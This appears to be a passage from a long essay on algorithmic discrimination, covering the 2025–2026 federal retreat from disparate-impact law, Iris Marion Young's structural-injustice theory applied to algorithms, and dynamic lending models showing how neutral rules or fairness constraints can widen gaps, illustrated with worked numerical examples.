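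Freeman's other complaint, about causation, does apply to disparate impact. A worker normally has to identify the particular rule that produced the disparity, which may be very difficult when a hiring process has twenty steps. Foster (2005), in *Causation in Antidiscrimination Law*, finds that courts reason similarly whether a case concerns intent or impact. Disparate-impact doctrine also does not prevent single-axis thinking, since Moore brought her claim under it.

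The remedy is narrow as well. After Griggs, Duke Power could no longer require diplomas and tests that had no proven link to the job, but the judgment did not improve schools for Black children in North Carolina. It did give the workers access to much better-paid jobs, which was a kind of structural change within one company. Finding "bad data" can be similarly valuable, as Obermeyer and colleagues' audit of the health care algorithm showed.

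Hoffmann's own recommendations are less specific. She asks researchers to study the institutions around algorithms, to examine how systems create advantage as well as disadvantage, and to stop treating algorithms as mere instruments for distributing goods. A hospital could not use these recommendations to decide whether to replace its algorithm. Early in the article she calls the limits "perhaps fatal", but at the end she writes that they are neither absolute nor impossible to overcome, and that she is not offering "some fatal diagnosis".

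### The federal retreat from disparate impact

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, on 23 April 2025. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and required agencies to give such cases low priority. In September 2025 the EEOC decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints, leaving workers to sue on their own. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

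The Transportation Department rescinded its own disparate impact rule in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department did the same in July and will now treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In October, Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the EEOC had voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants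 with criminal records.

The fullest legal argument comes from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch and wrote the June opinion against the EEOC's guidelines. The office objected that the guidelines pressure employers to consider race. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, quotes its view that the doctrine covers only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The office proposed three changes:

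- An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless the worker proved otherwise.
- The worker would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not some outside factor.
- The worker would have to identify an alternative that serves the employer equally well.

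Duke Power might have won under these rules. Its tests would have started with a presumption in their favour, and a vice president had testified that the requirements would generally improve the workforce. The company could have blamed the low pass rates on an outside factor, segregated schools. The workers' best argument would have been that a company with a history of open discrimination introduced the tests on the day the law took effect, which looks like intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court could have decided the case on that ground in 1971, but it chose a broader one.

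A person rejected by an algorithm would rarely have such evidence. A vendor may train one program for many clients, none of whom wants to exclude anyone. If the program learned from past hiring decisions, the employer could attribute the disparity to schools, neighbourhoods or other employers.

### What courts and states still allow

Workers can still bring disparate-impact cases at their own expense, because the doctrine remains part of Title VII. A president cannot repeal a statute, and the Office of Legal Counsel cannot bind judges. In May 2025, about three weeks after the executive order, a federal judge in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue a disparate-impact claim together against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. The applicants sued under a separate law against age discrimination.

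Students and passengers have less legal recourse than workers. In 2001 the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals could not sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Only the agencies could enforce those rules, so when an agency rescinds them, no one can sue in its place.

State and local laws fill part of the gap. California allows disparate-impact claims, and since October 2025 its employment regulations have expressly covered automated decision systems. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, promotion and similar decisions. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025, and New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools.

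The executive order told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws or whether those laws violate the Constitution. If the Supreme Court agreed that liability for effects alone forces employers to discriminate by race, its ruling would threaten the state laws as well as the federal one.

### What the critics lose

Freeman wrote in 1978 that Griggs "virtually coerces employers" into affirmative action, because an employer can avoid a lawsuit by making sure that enough minority applicants get through. He saw this pressure as a way to make up for the flaws of supposedly objective selection. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel also sees this pressure, which it calls a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate".

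Employers do face this pressure, but they can respond in other ways, such as dropping a useless test or proving that a useful one works. The Supreme Court had also already limited the pressure in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), when it ruled against New Haven for throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored high enough. The city needed strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact, and it did not have that evidence.

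Supporters of the withdrawal have presented it as a defeat for the critics, although Freeman and Crenshaw had criticised this body of law for covering too little and the administration thinks it covers too much. *Trump Admin Strikes Against DEI on 'Disparate Impact'* (O'Neil, 2026) describes the withdrawal as undermining critical race theory, the school of legal thought that Crenshaw helped to found. Withdrawing the doctrine does not help the women at General Motors, and a Black woman in Moore's position would lose even the weak claim that Moore had.

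In *Race, Reform, and Retrenchment* (1988), Crenshaw warned fellow critics against dismissing civil rights law. She agreed that it could make the remaining inequality look legitimate, but argued that the language of rights had also given Black Americans an effective way to demand change. The same warning applies to Hoffmann's argument, because none of her alternatives to antidiscrimination law would give a rejected applicant a right to sue.

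The loss may be smaller than it looks. The legal scholar Michael Selmi argued in *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?* (2006) that the doctrine had achieved little outside challenges to written tests, and that relying on it had kept courts from developing a broader idea of intentional discrimination. If he is right, critics could argue for that broader idea, which would help most when an employer knows that its software excludes a group and keeps using it.

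Nobody can prove that knowledge unless someone has measured the effect. The EEOC's guidelines tell employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affect each group, but the agency has proposed rescinding the guidelines. In July 2026 it also voted to scrap the EEO-1, an annual report in which larger employers count their staff by race, sex and type of job. In *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, Morrissette (2026) urged readers to defend the report before public comments closed in August. The report counts employees, not applicants, so it cannot show whom a screening program rejected.

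Data on applicants can show that, and the EEOC's four-fifths test remains useful for analysing such data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to individual positions in one vendor's records. It found adverse impact against Black applicants in about a tenth of the testable positions, although the vendor's overall figures passed. Researchers can still use the test after the guidelines are gone, but employers and vendors will have less reason to keep the records it requires.

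## Structural injustice as an account of algorithmic harm, 2020 to 2025

From 2020, philosophers writing about algorithms took up a theory of structural injustice that the political theorist Iris Marion Young had developed to explain harms such as homelessness and sweatshop labour. Her theory doesn't require a defendant or a rule that the defendant chose. A disparate impact claim requires both, although it doesn't require a bad motive.

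### Sandy's search for an apartment

Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, tells the story of Sandy, a white single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer has bought her run-down building in the city to turn it into condominiums. Sandy already spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for somewhere closer to work, but the few apartments near the mall are too expensive. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom apartment 45 minutes' drive from her job and uses her savings for a down payment on a car. The landlord then requires a deposit of three months' rent, as landlords there typically do. She cannot pay it and may become homeless.

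Nobody in the story mistreats Sandy, and one letting agent goes out of his way to help her. Young still calls her situation an injustice and not bad luck, because the shortage of cheap housing is a predictable result of how markets, planning and finance work. Few of the people who contribute to the shortage want anyone to lose a home. Investors pay for condominiums because young professionals want to live in the centre. Other people move to the suburbs for better schools and shops, which brings more of both to the suburbs and leaves some city neighbourhoods poorer.

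Young uses "structure" to mean the social positions people occupy, along with the rules, resources and physical surroundings that limit what people in those positions can do. A railway line built decades ago is part of the structure if it determines who can get to work.

Young's story contains no algorithm, but suppose the landlord buys a score that predicts who will pay rent late, and the score is equally accurate for Black and white tenants. Sandy scores badly because she has no savings. The score is one more obstacle for her, but an audit comparing its accuracy by race would find nothing wrong.

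### Liability and political responsibility

Young thinks people fail to see such harms as injustices because they look for someone to blame and find nobody. She calls this the liability model. She thinks it fits cases like a landlord who discriminates or a bank that refuses loans to whole neighbourhoods, and she wants society to keep punishing them. For the housing shortage, she proposes "political responsibility", which falls on everyone whose actions contribute to the shortage.

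| | Liability | Political responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears it | Those who caused the harm, which clears the others | Everyone who takes part in the process |
| What is wrong | Someone broke an accepted rule | Following the accepted rules does harm |
| Main purpose | To punish or compensate for a past act | To change something that is still going on |
| What it requires | A definite penalty or payment | Whatever will help, at each person's discretion |
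| How people meet it | Each answers for their own act | By acting with others |

Victims share this responsibility. Young thinks they should often take the lead, because tenants like Sandy have the most at stake and know things about housing policy that officials may not.

Young argues that the demands of this responsibility vary. She is replying to the objection that if nearly everyone is responsible for nearly everything, in practice nobody may act. In her view, people should do more about severe injustices, and should consider their connection to the process, their power over it, the privileges they gain from it and their interest in changing it. With the rent score, the vendor has the most power over the software, landlords benefit from it, and the city council has more influence over the supply of housing than either of them.

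Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli argue in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, a review of Young's later book on the subject, that she gave up on liability too soon. If two people each light a fire big enough to burn down a house, and the fires merge, both are liable, so blaming one contributor need not clear another. They also trace Sandy's trouble to political leaders who chose how much to spend on social housing.

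Their objection about incentives is harder to answer. If responsibility concerns only the future, a company that ignored a problem for twenty years would owe no more than one that had just heard of it. Barry and Ferracioli add that blaming Nike helped mobilise consumers against sweatshops, whereas Young feared that blame would make people defensive.

These objections are reasons to keep liability, which Young also wanted to do, and they do not undermine her description of the harm. A vendor that knows that its score excludes reliable tenants could be liable for that exclusion and also share responsibility for the housing shortage.

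### Fairness metrics as ideal theory

Fazelpour and Lipton explain why fairness metrics have trouble with this kind of harm. In political philosophy, ideal theory is the method of describing a perfectly just society, measuring how far the real one falls short, and trying to close the gap. Researchers on fair algorithms do the same on a small scale when they choose an ideal, such as equal selection rates, and adjust the algorithm until the rates match.

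Two identical gaps can have different causes. Selective US universities may admit white applicants at a lower rate than Asian American applicants, and Black applicants at a lower rate than white applicants. Both gaps violate demographic parity, but the first exists despite discrimination against Asian Americans, whereas discrimination helped to cause the second.

Closing a gap without knowing its cause can also hurt the people it was meant to help. Fazelpour and Lipton discuss programs that must select men and women at the same rate without using anyone's gender. When Lipton and two colleagues tested such a program on real applications to a graduate course in computer science, it favoured applicants in the subfields that women tend to choose.

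As a simplified example, suppose a department has 60 places and fills them from two subfields, human–computer interaction (HCI) and machine learning. It first admits 20% of HCI applicants and 40% of machine learning applicants. If the program can base its decisions only on an applicant's subfield, it must admit 30% of applicants from each to equalise the admission rates for men and women.

| | Applicants | Admitted before | Admitted after |
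|---|---|---|---|
| Women in HCI | 60 | 12 | 18 |
| Men in HCI | 40 | 8 | 12 |
| Women in machine learning | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| Men in machine learning | 80 | 32 | 24 |
| All women | 80 | 20 (25%) | 24 (30%) |
| All men | 120 | 40 (33%) | 36 (30%) |

The program now meets demographic parity, but it admits fewer women to machine learning, where they were already scarce, and more men to HCI.

Fazelpour and Lipton prefer a non-ideal approach, taken from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. This approach begins with a complaint, looks for its causes, and asks who ought to put them right. On this approach, they read the proofs that fairness metrics conflict as showing the limits of what one decision-maker can do. A court controls its own predictions but not the rates at which groups reoffend, so it cannot remove every disparity by itself. They offer no procedure for deciding what the court should do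 instead, and say that the decision will need human judgment for the foreseeable future.

In 2022 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applied Young's theory directly to fairness research. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) quotes her conclusion that algorithmic fairness "does not accommodate structural injustices in its current scope", because it reduces fairness to a single metric and leaves out "power structures and social dynamics". Her criticism is broader than the charge of ideal theory. For Young, justice also concerns domination, so banks could distribute loans evenly and still leave borrowers subject to the power of whoever sets the terms.

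### Impact on existing inequality

Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, propose a more definite structural test for discrimination, limited to race in the United States. They consider a use of an algorithm discriminatory if it harms marginalised people in ways that add to racial stratification.

By this test, even perfect predictions can discriminate. Suppose a company promotes Black employees less often because its managers are racist. An algorithm that predicts promotions without error will give Black applicants lower scores, and the company will hire fewer of them, even though the algorithm satisfies equalised odds. Car insurance raises the same problem. A driver who commutes at odd hours to a badly paid job may pass through dangerous neighbourhoods. An insurer that tracks the car may accurately predict more claims and charge a higher premium, which makes the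 driver poorer.

The test also permits different treatment by race. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has proposed a higher risk threshold for Black suspects, because wrongful detention does more damage in Black communities. Deborah Hellman objects that a benefit to other Black people cannot make up for unfairness to the people the algorithm scores. Kassam and Marino reply that fairness may not be the central value in fighting racism. They do not say what a court should tell a white defendant it detains after releasing a Black defendant with the same score.

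Structures also include beliefs about what counts as ability. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), on AI in education, considers language assessment systems that may treat mainstream US English as normal and African American Language as ungrammatical. An engineer could reduce these systems' errors for speakers of African American Language without questioning the belief that their way of speaking is inferior.

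The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane is more concerned with how researchers work. In *Algorithmic Injustices*, Birhane and Cummins (2019) propose a "relational ethics" that starts with the people a system harms most and puts understanding ahead of prediction. For example, researchers studying a prison system would ask why crime follows certain patterns before building a tool to predict it. They also treat classification as a practice that helps create social order, and definitions of fairness as provisional. *Five views on the foundations of data science* summarises a related point of Birhane's, that even deciding not to look for bias reflects someone's values, and that developers should not make such choices alone.

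This adds a reason to involve the people affected, much like Young's reason for wanting tenants to lead. It is less useful to a hospital that has to choose patients this week. "Start with those worst affected" does not settle disagreements among them, and somebody still has to choose a definition of fairness, even a provisional one.

### Whether a developer can repair a society

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank whose algorithm approves fewer loans for an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after accounting for income, assets, education and credit history, which differ because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. Some people would call the algorithm unbiased because it is accurate, while others would call it biased because it adds to racial inequality in wealth. The paper argues against imposing the second, egalitarian view of bias on people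 who do not share it.

The bank did not cause the discrimination and cannot end it. If it ignored credit history, it might lend to people who could not repay and leave them worse off. A company may also say that its first duty is to its shareholders. Kassam and Marino answer that this duty has moral limits, and that many firms have publicly committed to racial equality anyway.

Young's theory suggests a better answer: limited power reduces the bank's responsibility but doesn't remove it. The bank could publish the pattern it found, test whether smaller loans or longer terms would let more people repay, and support changes that it cannot make alone. Green's programme for reforming algorithmic decisions develops this idea. But Young's theory doesn't specify how much the bank must do, and a bank could exploit this by doing very little.

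### Group metrics as a test for structural injustice

Hertweck and colleagues defend group metrics with an idea they call approximate justice. Theories of distributive justice describe what each person should get, but in any real system some people get less than they should. Group metrics test whether these shortfalls affect one group more than others, a pattern Hertweck and colleagues call structural injustice.

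In one of their examples, all the students under review deserve a B, but the teacher gives a C to those in group 2. If group 2 is small, the grades vary little overall, so a check on individuals might miss the problem, but comparing group averages reveals it. In another example, a clerk decides every loan by tossing a coin, which treats the groups alike but is unjust to individuals who would repay a loan and are refused one.

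The right statistic to compare depends on what people are supposed to get. Suppose everyone needs 5 units of food to survive. In one group of 100, 95 people have 5.1 units and five have none. In another, 95 have 4.9 units and five have 20. The second group has the higher average, 5.7 units compared with 4.8, but 95 of its members will starve. An auditor who cares about survival should compare the share of each group with at least 5 units.

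Hertweck and colleagues agree with Kasirzadeh that a good result does not prove a system just. They use "structural injustice" only for what can be detected in a system's own data, a much narrower meaning than Young's. Young's account does not need a wrongdoer like the teacher in their first example. In Young's example, Sandy's landlord asks every tenant for the same deposit. If the ideal is that anyone who can pay the deposit gets an apartment, he makes no mistakes, and a metric for unevenly distributed mistakes will detect none.

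A gap between groups can therefore be evidence of structural injustice, as it was in Obermeyer and colleagues' health care audit, but the lack of a gap is little help in judging whether the structure is just.

### A camera and a crime forecast

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, ask whether a prediction works only because society is unjust. They compare two systems for dispatching police patrols. One forecasts crime from records of past crime. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches footage from nearby cameras for suspects and directs officers to them.

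The forecast and the cameras both lead to more police in minority neighbourhoods, where innocent residents then face more stops and searches. Yet the forecast seems less fair. Error rates do not explain why, because the forecast would still seem less fair if the police required stronger evidence from it until its error rate matched the cameras'. The influence of race does not explain it either, since racial segregation affects where police are sent under both systems.

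Loi and colleagues argue that crime records and camera footage differ in what makes them informative. Past crime predicts future crime partly because redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, led to segregation, poor schools, unemployment and concentrated poverty. Without that history, old crime records would be a poor guide to future crime, but a camera would still record an assault just as well.

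Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods of equal size that together have 60 assaults a year. The table compares this city with the same city if the injustice had never happened.

| | Actual city | City without the injustice |
|---|---|---|
| Assaults in the minority neighbourhood | 50 | 30 |
| Assaults in the other neighbourhood | 10 | 30 |
| Chance that the next assault is in the minority neighbourhood, judging by past records | 83% | 50% |
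| Share of assaults that the cameras record | 90% | 90% |

To apply the test, an auditor identifies what connects the evidence to the outcome, and whether that connection is part of a structural injustice. If it is, the auditor imagines a similar world without the injustice and asks whether the evidence would still point to the outcome. In the imagined city, the records give the police no reason to prefer one neighbourhood, so the forecast fails the test and the cameras pass. Some other forecasts pass because crowded stations would attract pickpockets in a just society too, and a run of burglaries on one block would still suggest another burglary.

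Failing the test is a reason for caution about punishing people, not a ban. It is also an extra reason to help them. The city could use the same crime records to decide where to install street lights. Loi and colleagues apply this to a scarce drug that works less well for three kinds of patient:

- Some have a gene that interferes with the drug. The evidence passes, because the gene would have the same effect in a just society.
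- Others have diabetes, which poverty may have helped to cause. This passes as well, because the drug would still work less well in their bodies.
- The rest have unstable housing and miss appointments. This fails, and the hospital should offer transport or housing help before it considers refusing the drug.

The second result is uncomfortable because it may allow a hospital to refuse treatment to people who are ill because of injustice. Loi and colleagues accept that refusal compounds the injustice, but point out that help with transport would not make the drug work better.

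They also think COMPAS would fail because it relies on factors, such as past arrests and employment, that reflect structural disadvantage. A tool that used only threats made during the crime, or a stated plan to flee, might pass. Nobody can observe the just society that the test refers to, but Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough. Eyewitnesses would almost certainly still be useful there, while postcodes would probably stop predicting who repays a loan.

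Many cases lie between these two. In a just society, a criminal record might still predict reoffending, but less well. The test is whether evidence would keep its value, with no threshold for how much it may lose before it fails. This gap matters in practice because bail courts constantly use criminal records.

### Measuring places as well as people

An audit by race would overlook Sandy, who is white, and might overlook differences among Black women who live in very different places. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, a position paper first circulated in 2025, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure the conditions people live in. Kasirzadeh is a co-author.

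They define a social determinant as a feature of a shared setting, such as a neighbourhood or a school, that varies largely because of social forces. If the feature is an average over the people in an area, the area's boundaries must not depend on what those people are like. School funding per pupil in a zip code qualifies, but the zip code itself does not, because it is not something a government can improve. The racial makeup of a redlined district does not qualify either, because officials drew those districts by race. Many standard datasets for testing fair algorithms contain no addresses, so researchers who use them cannot study these determinants.

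To show what can go wrong, Tang and colleagues model a selective college that reserves places for minority applicants. Applicants come from either a rich region or a poor one, and minority applicants more often come from the poor one. Tang and colleagues assume that race makes no difference to test scores within each region, which they acknowledge leaves out racism within schools.

In this illustration of the model, the college has 200 places and at first admits everyone who scores 80 or more. It then reserves 90 places for minority applicants, which lowers their cut-off to 70 and raises everyone else's to 85.

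| | Applicants | Admitted on score alone | Admitted with the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, poor region | 200 | 20 (10%) | 50 (25%) |
| Minority, rich region | 100 | 30 (30%) | 40 (40%) |
| Others, poor region | 300 | 30 (10%) | 20 (7%) |
| Others, rich region | 400 | 120 (30%) | 90 (23%) |

The quota helps the 200 minority applicants from the poor region most, but it makes admission harder for the 300 other applicants who went to the same poor schools. They now need 15 more points than minority applicants from the rich region.

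Tang and colleagues prove that this must happen if the difference in scores between the regions is small enough relative to the quota. They infer the paradox that a quota is more likely to create new injustice as the regions become more equal. The proof does not establish this, because it does not show that a large regional difference prevents the harm. In the example, the difference is too large for the proof to apply, and the harm still occurs. The simpler conclusion, that a remedy based only on race can pass over people with the same disadvantage, still holds.

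Their census data show that a single racial category can cover large differences in income. In California in 2023, Black women in the least deprived areas had a median income of $38,000, compared with $23,800 in areas of middling deprivation and $18,800 in the most deprived. Women who earn more can afford to live in less deprived areas, so the figures do not show that the areas caused the difference.

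The medical data come closer to showing a barrier. Tang and colleagues examined about 54,000 breast screening records from one US health system, which uses the same guideline in all its regions. White women in poor areas had their first screening more than three years later, on average, than white women in rich areas. In a simulation with 10,000 screenings in the poor region, screening women at the ages usual in the rich region raised early detections from 1,367 to 1,461, an increase of about 7%. Some increase was inevitable because the simulation counts any first screening at or before the onset of cancer as an early detection. Tang and colleagues do not claim that the result measures the effect of removing real barriers.

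Tang and colleagues argue that area deprivation differs from a protected characteristic because it describes conditions that people share and a government can change. Their proposed metric, "Social Determinant Parity", still compares outcomes across levels of deprivation just as demographic parity compares them across races, but the remedy may be different. For example, a health system that finds late screening in one district can send a mobile clinic there.

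The metric partly answers the objection that structures are too hard to measure. Researchers can count bus routes, clinics and affordable apartments, and could have found Sandy's problem that way. But a single count does not show whether an algorithm is making the inequality worse. To show that, researchers need a model of how each round of decisions affects the next.

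## How a neutral rule can widen a gap, 2018 to 2024

A lender's decisions affect the credit scores of people it may judge again, because repaying a loan raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it. An auditor who calculates a fairness metric from one round of applications cannot see these changes. Two lenders could have identical selection and error rates this year and leave their borrowers in very different positions next year.

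A fairness metric can improve while differences between individuals grow. *Systemic Fairness* (2023) describes simulations of repeated loan applications in which the gap between two groups' true positive rates steadily shrank. Meanwhile, the quality scores of strong and weak applicants moved further apart, because repaying raised an applicant's score and defaulting lowered it. This made strong applicants easier for the lender to recognise, which narrowed the gap in true positive rates.

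A system that is fair at first can also become unfair over time. *FairSense* (2025) gives the example of a lender whose system satisfies demographic parity when it is new. Rejected applicants apply for other loans, and each new credit check lowers their scores, making another rejection more likely.

### Loans that leave borrowers worse off

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied what fairness constraints do to borrowers after one round of lending. In their simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. For someone who repays with probability *q*, this gives:

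expected change in score = 75*q* − 150(1 − *q*)

The change is positive only if *q* is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank's break-even point is a *q* of 0.8. People between the two points would gain from a loan on average, but the bank would lose money on them. A bank that only maximises profit may therefore lend too little to a poorer group, but it will not lower that group's average score. Liu and colleagues proved this for whenever the bank's break-even point is the higher of the two.

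Demographic parity can remove that protection. Suppose a poorer group of 100 people contains 20 who repay with probability 0.9, 20 with probability 0.7 and 60 with probability 0.5. A richer group of 900 contains 720 who repay with probability 0.9 and 180 with probability 0.5. Without a constraint, the bank lends only to people who repay with probability 0.9, who make up 20% of the poorer group and 80% of the richer one. Under demographic parity, it must lend to the same share of each group. Most of its profit comes from the richer group, so it lends to 80% of each. In the table, a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 4.

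| Rule | Loans in the poorer group | Average change in the poorer group's scores | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20 | +10.5 | 370 |
| Demographic parity | 80 | −3 | 300 |
| Best for the poorer group's scores | 40 | +12 | 360 |

Demographic parity makes both the bank and the poorer group worse off here, because half of the poorer group's loans go to people who are as likely to default as to repay. Liu and colleagues call a fall in a group's average score "active harm". They use "relative harm" when the score is lower than it would have been without the constraint.

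They found the same pattern in a simulation based on 301,536 real credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity left them about as well off as no constraint did. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent so cautiously that neither constraint caused active harm.

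Equal opportunity is not always the safer choice. Under it, the bank in the example above would make about 85 loans in the poorer group, and that group's average score would fall by 4.8 points. In other cases, particularly when inequality within the disadvantaged group is high, equal opportunity can make the bank lend less to that group than it would with no constraint.

The result shows only that a constraint can do harm. If the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, lending more to them is more likely to help. As an alternative to both metrics, Liu and colleagues suggest raising the group's scores as much as possible within a limit on lost profit. In the table, the bank would do this by making 40 loans, at a cost of 10 out of 370 in profit. But to find the right number of loans, it would have to know how loans affect borrowers.

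### When refusal also does harm

In the calculations so far, a person the bank refuses stays where they were. Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, assumed instead that refusal can set people back because they cannot start a business or move to a better neighbourhood. In their model, borrowers keep most of their average chance of repaying in the next round, and people without loans move to a fixed chance.

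Suppose borrowers keep 95% of their average and refused applicants move to 0.3. A group starts with an average of 0.6. If the lender approves the best half, who average 0.8, the group's next average is:

0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.53

If the lender approves the best 80%, who average 0.7, the next average is 0.59. Lending more widely now protects the group.

Williams and Kolter showed that in this setting a profit-maximising lender can create a permanent gap between two groups. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and similar constraints close the gap if the lender estimates repayment correctly. If it misjudges the two groups to different degrees, the gap almost always remains even with a constraint. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018) found in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* that demographic parity can also make two groups equal while leaving both less qualified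 than before.

The two models differ on what happens to people after a lender refuses them. This probably varies between credit cards and mortgages, so neither result can settle whether lenders in general should use a fairness constraint.

### One cut-off for everyone

In *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, Zhang and Hosoi (2024) asked whether a lender could stop a gap from growing by choosing the right approval cut-off. They drew on Young's idea of injustice without a culprit and Green's idea of changing a decision's consequences. Their example is a mortgage lender that knows each applicant's chance of repaying, *q*, and applies the same cut-off to everyone because the law forbids separate approval rules by race.

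An approved borrower who repays gains *k*, which is added to their *q* for the next round. One who pays late loses *ck*, so *c* measures how severe the penalty is compared with the reward. Refused applicants keep the same *q*, and nobody can go below 0 or above 1. Away from those limits:

expected change in *q* = *k*[*q* − *c*(1 − *q*)]

A borrower expects to gain if *q* is above *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). With *c* = 2, the break-even point is two thirds, as in the simulation by Liu and colleagues.

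Zhang and Hosoi state that the advantaged group's average will rise by at least as much as the disadvantaged group's, whatever the cut-off, under two conditions:

- At every level of *q*, the share of people below that level is no larger in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged group.
- Nobody reaches 0 or 1 during the round.

More people in the advantaged group then get loans, and borrowers with a higher *q* expect to gain more from them. The gap still grows or stays the same, even though the rule treats everyone alike.

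The claim does not hold "whatever the cut-off". Suppose *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 2, everyone in the richer group has a *q* of 0.5, and the poorer group is split equally between 0.5 and 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.4, the richer group loses 0.05 on average and the poorer group only 0.025, so the gap narrows. The claim holds if the cut-off is no lower than the borrowers' break-even point. Below that point, the lender can narrow the gap only by making loans that leave the borrowers worse off on average. The wording in the paper's abstract is more careful because it excludes policies that are not Pareto optimal, meaning that another policy would help one group without hurting the other.

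### A worked example

Suppose *k* = 0.1, everyone in a richer group starts at *q* = 0.9, and everyone in a poorer group starts at 0.7. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. The lender's cut-off is 0.7, so it approves everyone in the first round. With *c* = 2, the richer group gains 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.07 and the poorer group gains 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.01, so the gap between them grows from 0.20 to 0.26.

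| Penalty for paying late | Richer group's gain | Poorer group's gain | Gap after one round | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 2 for everyone | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| *c* = 0 for everyone | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0 |
| *c* = 0 for the poorer group only | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

With the penalty abolished for everyone, the gap grows by 0.02 in the first round instead of 0.06. Abolishing it only for the poorer group holds the gap steady.

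The last column shows why one round is not enough. A borrower in the richer group who repays in the first round reaches the maximum of 1. With no penalty, nobody falls, so the poorer group eventually catches up. If only the poorer group is exempt from the penalty, it ends up slightly ahead.

With *c* = 2 for everyone, the long-run gap between the two groups' averages is the same as at the start, but each group has split. About 95% of the richer group and 53% of the poorer group end up certain to repay. The others have fallen below 0.7, and the lender refuses them in every later round. An auditor who compared only the two averages would miss this split. Zhang and Hosoi prove that it is general, with everyone eventually either certain to repay or below the cut-off.

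### Changing the penalty or the threshold

Zhang and Hosoi compared three policies. A government could change only the cut-off, lower the penalty for everybody, or lower it by twice as much for the disadvantaged group alone. They scored each policy by the remaining gap and the total change in the two groups' averages, and varied the weight given to each measure. As printed, their formula uses the absolute size of each group's change, so a loss would count as a gain.

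In simulations with invented populations, changing only the cut-off was the favoured option under a strong preference for equality. It made the groups more equal by holding back the better-off group, without helping anyone. When the aim was the largest total gain, lowering the penalty for the disadvantaged group was more often favoured.

The worked example shows how the second finding can happen. Lowering *c* from 2 to 1.5 for everyone raises the groups' first-round gains to 0.075 and 0.025, a total of 0.10. Lowering it to 1 for the poorer group alone gives gains of 0.07 and 0.04, a total of 0.11. The poorer group pays late more often, so a smaller penalty helps it more.

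Zhang and Hosoi then used mortgage data from Massachusetts. The records that lenders must publish for 2021 include applicants' race but not whether they paid on time. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages, publishes payment histories but not borrowers' race. They trained a model on 8,867 Fannie Mae loans from 2017 to predict late payment, using only the four features they took from both sources, such as loan size and the borrower's debts relative to income. They then applied the model to the 2021 applicants and simulated 20 rounds of lending.

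White applicants had better predicted repayment than Black applicants at every level, as the proposition requires. The best policy then depended on the penalty:

- If *c* was below 1, the choice hardly mattered, because both groups approached certain repayment anyway.
- If *c* was above 1 and the government could lower it a great deal, lowering it for everyone was best.
- If *c* was above 1 and only a small reduction was possible, the paper is unclear. It recommends changing only the cut-off for a policymaker who prefers equality, but describes this as lowering the penalty for one group.

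In practice, a government could reduce how much one late payment lowers a credit score. It could also make it easier to get forbearance, which lets borrowers pause their payments. Zhang and Hosoi think their model may suit tenants better than homeowners, because a landlord may file for eviction after a single missed payment.

### What the model leaves out

The mortgage simulation is weak evidence about Massachusetts. In a linear version of the prediction model, the four features explained only about 2% of the variation in late payment. Adding credit scores, which the 2021 records do not include, raised this to 7%. The data also cover only mortgage applicants, so they omit people who did not apply because they did not expect to get a mortgage.

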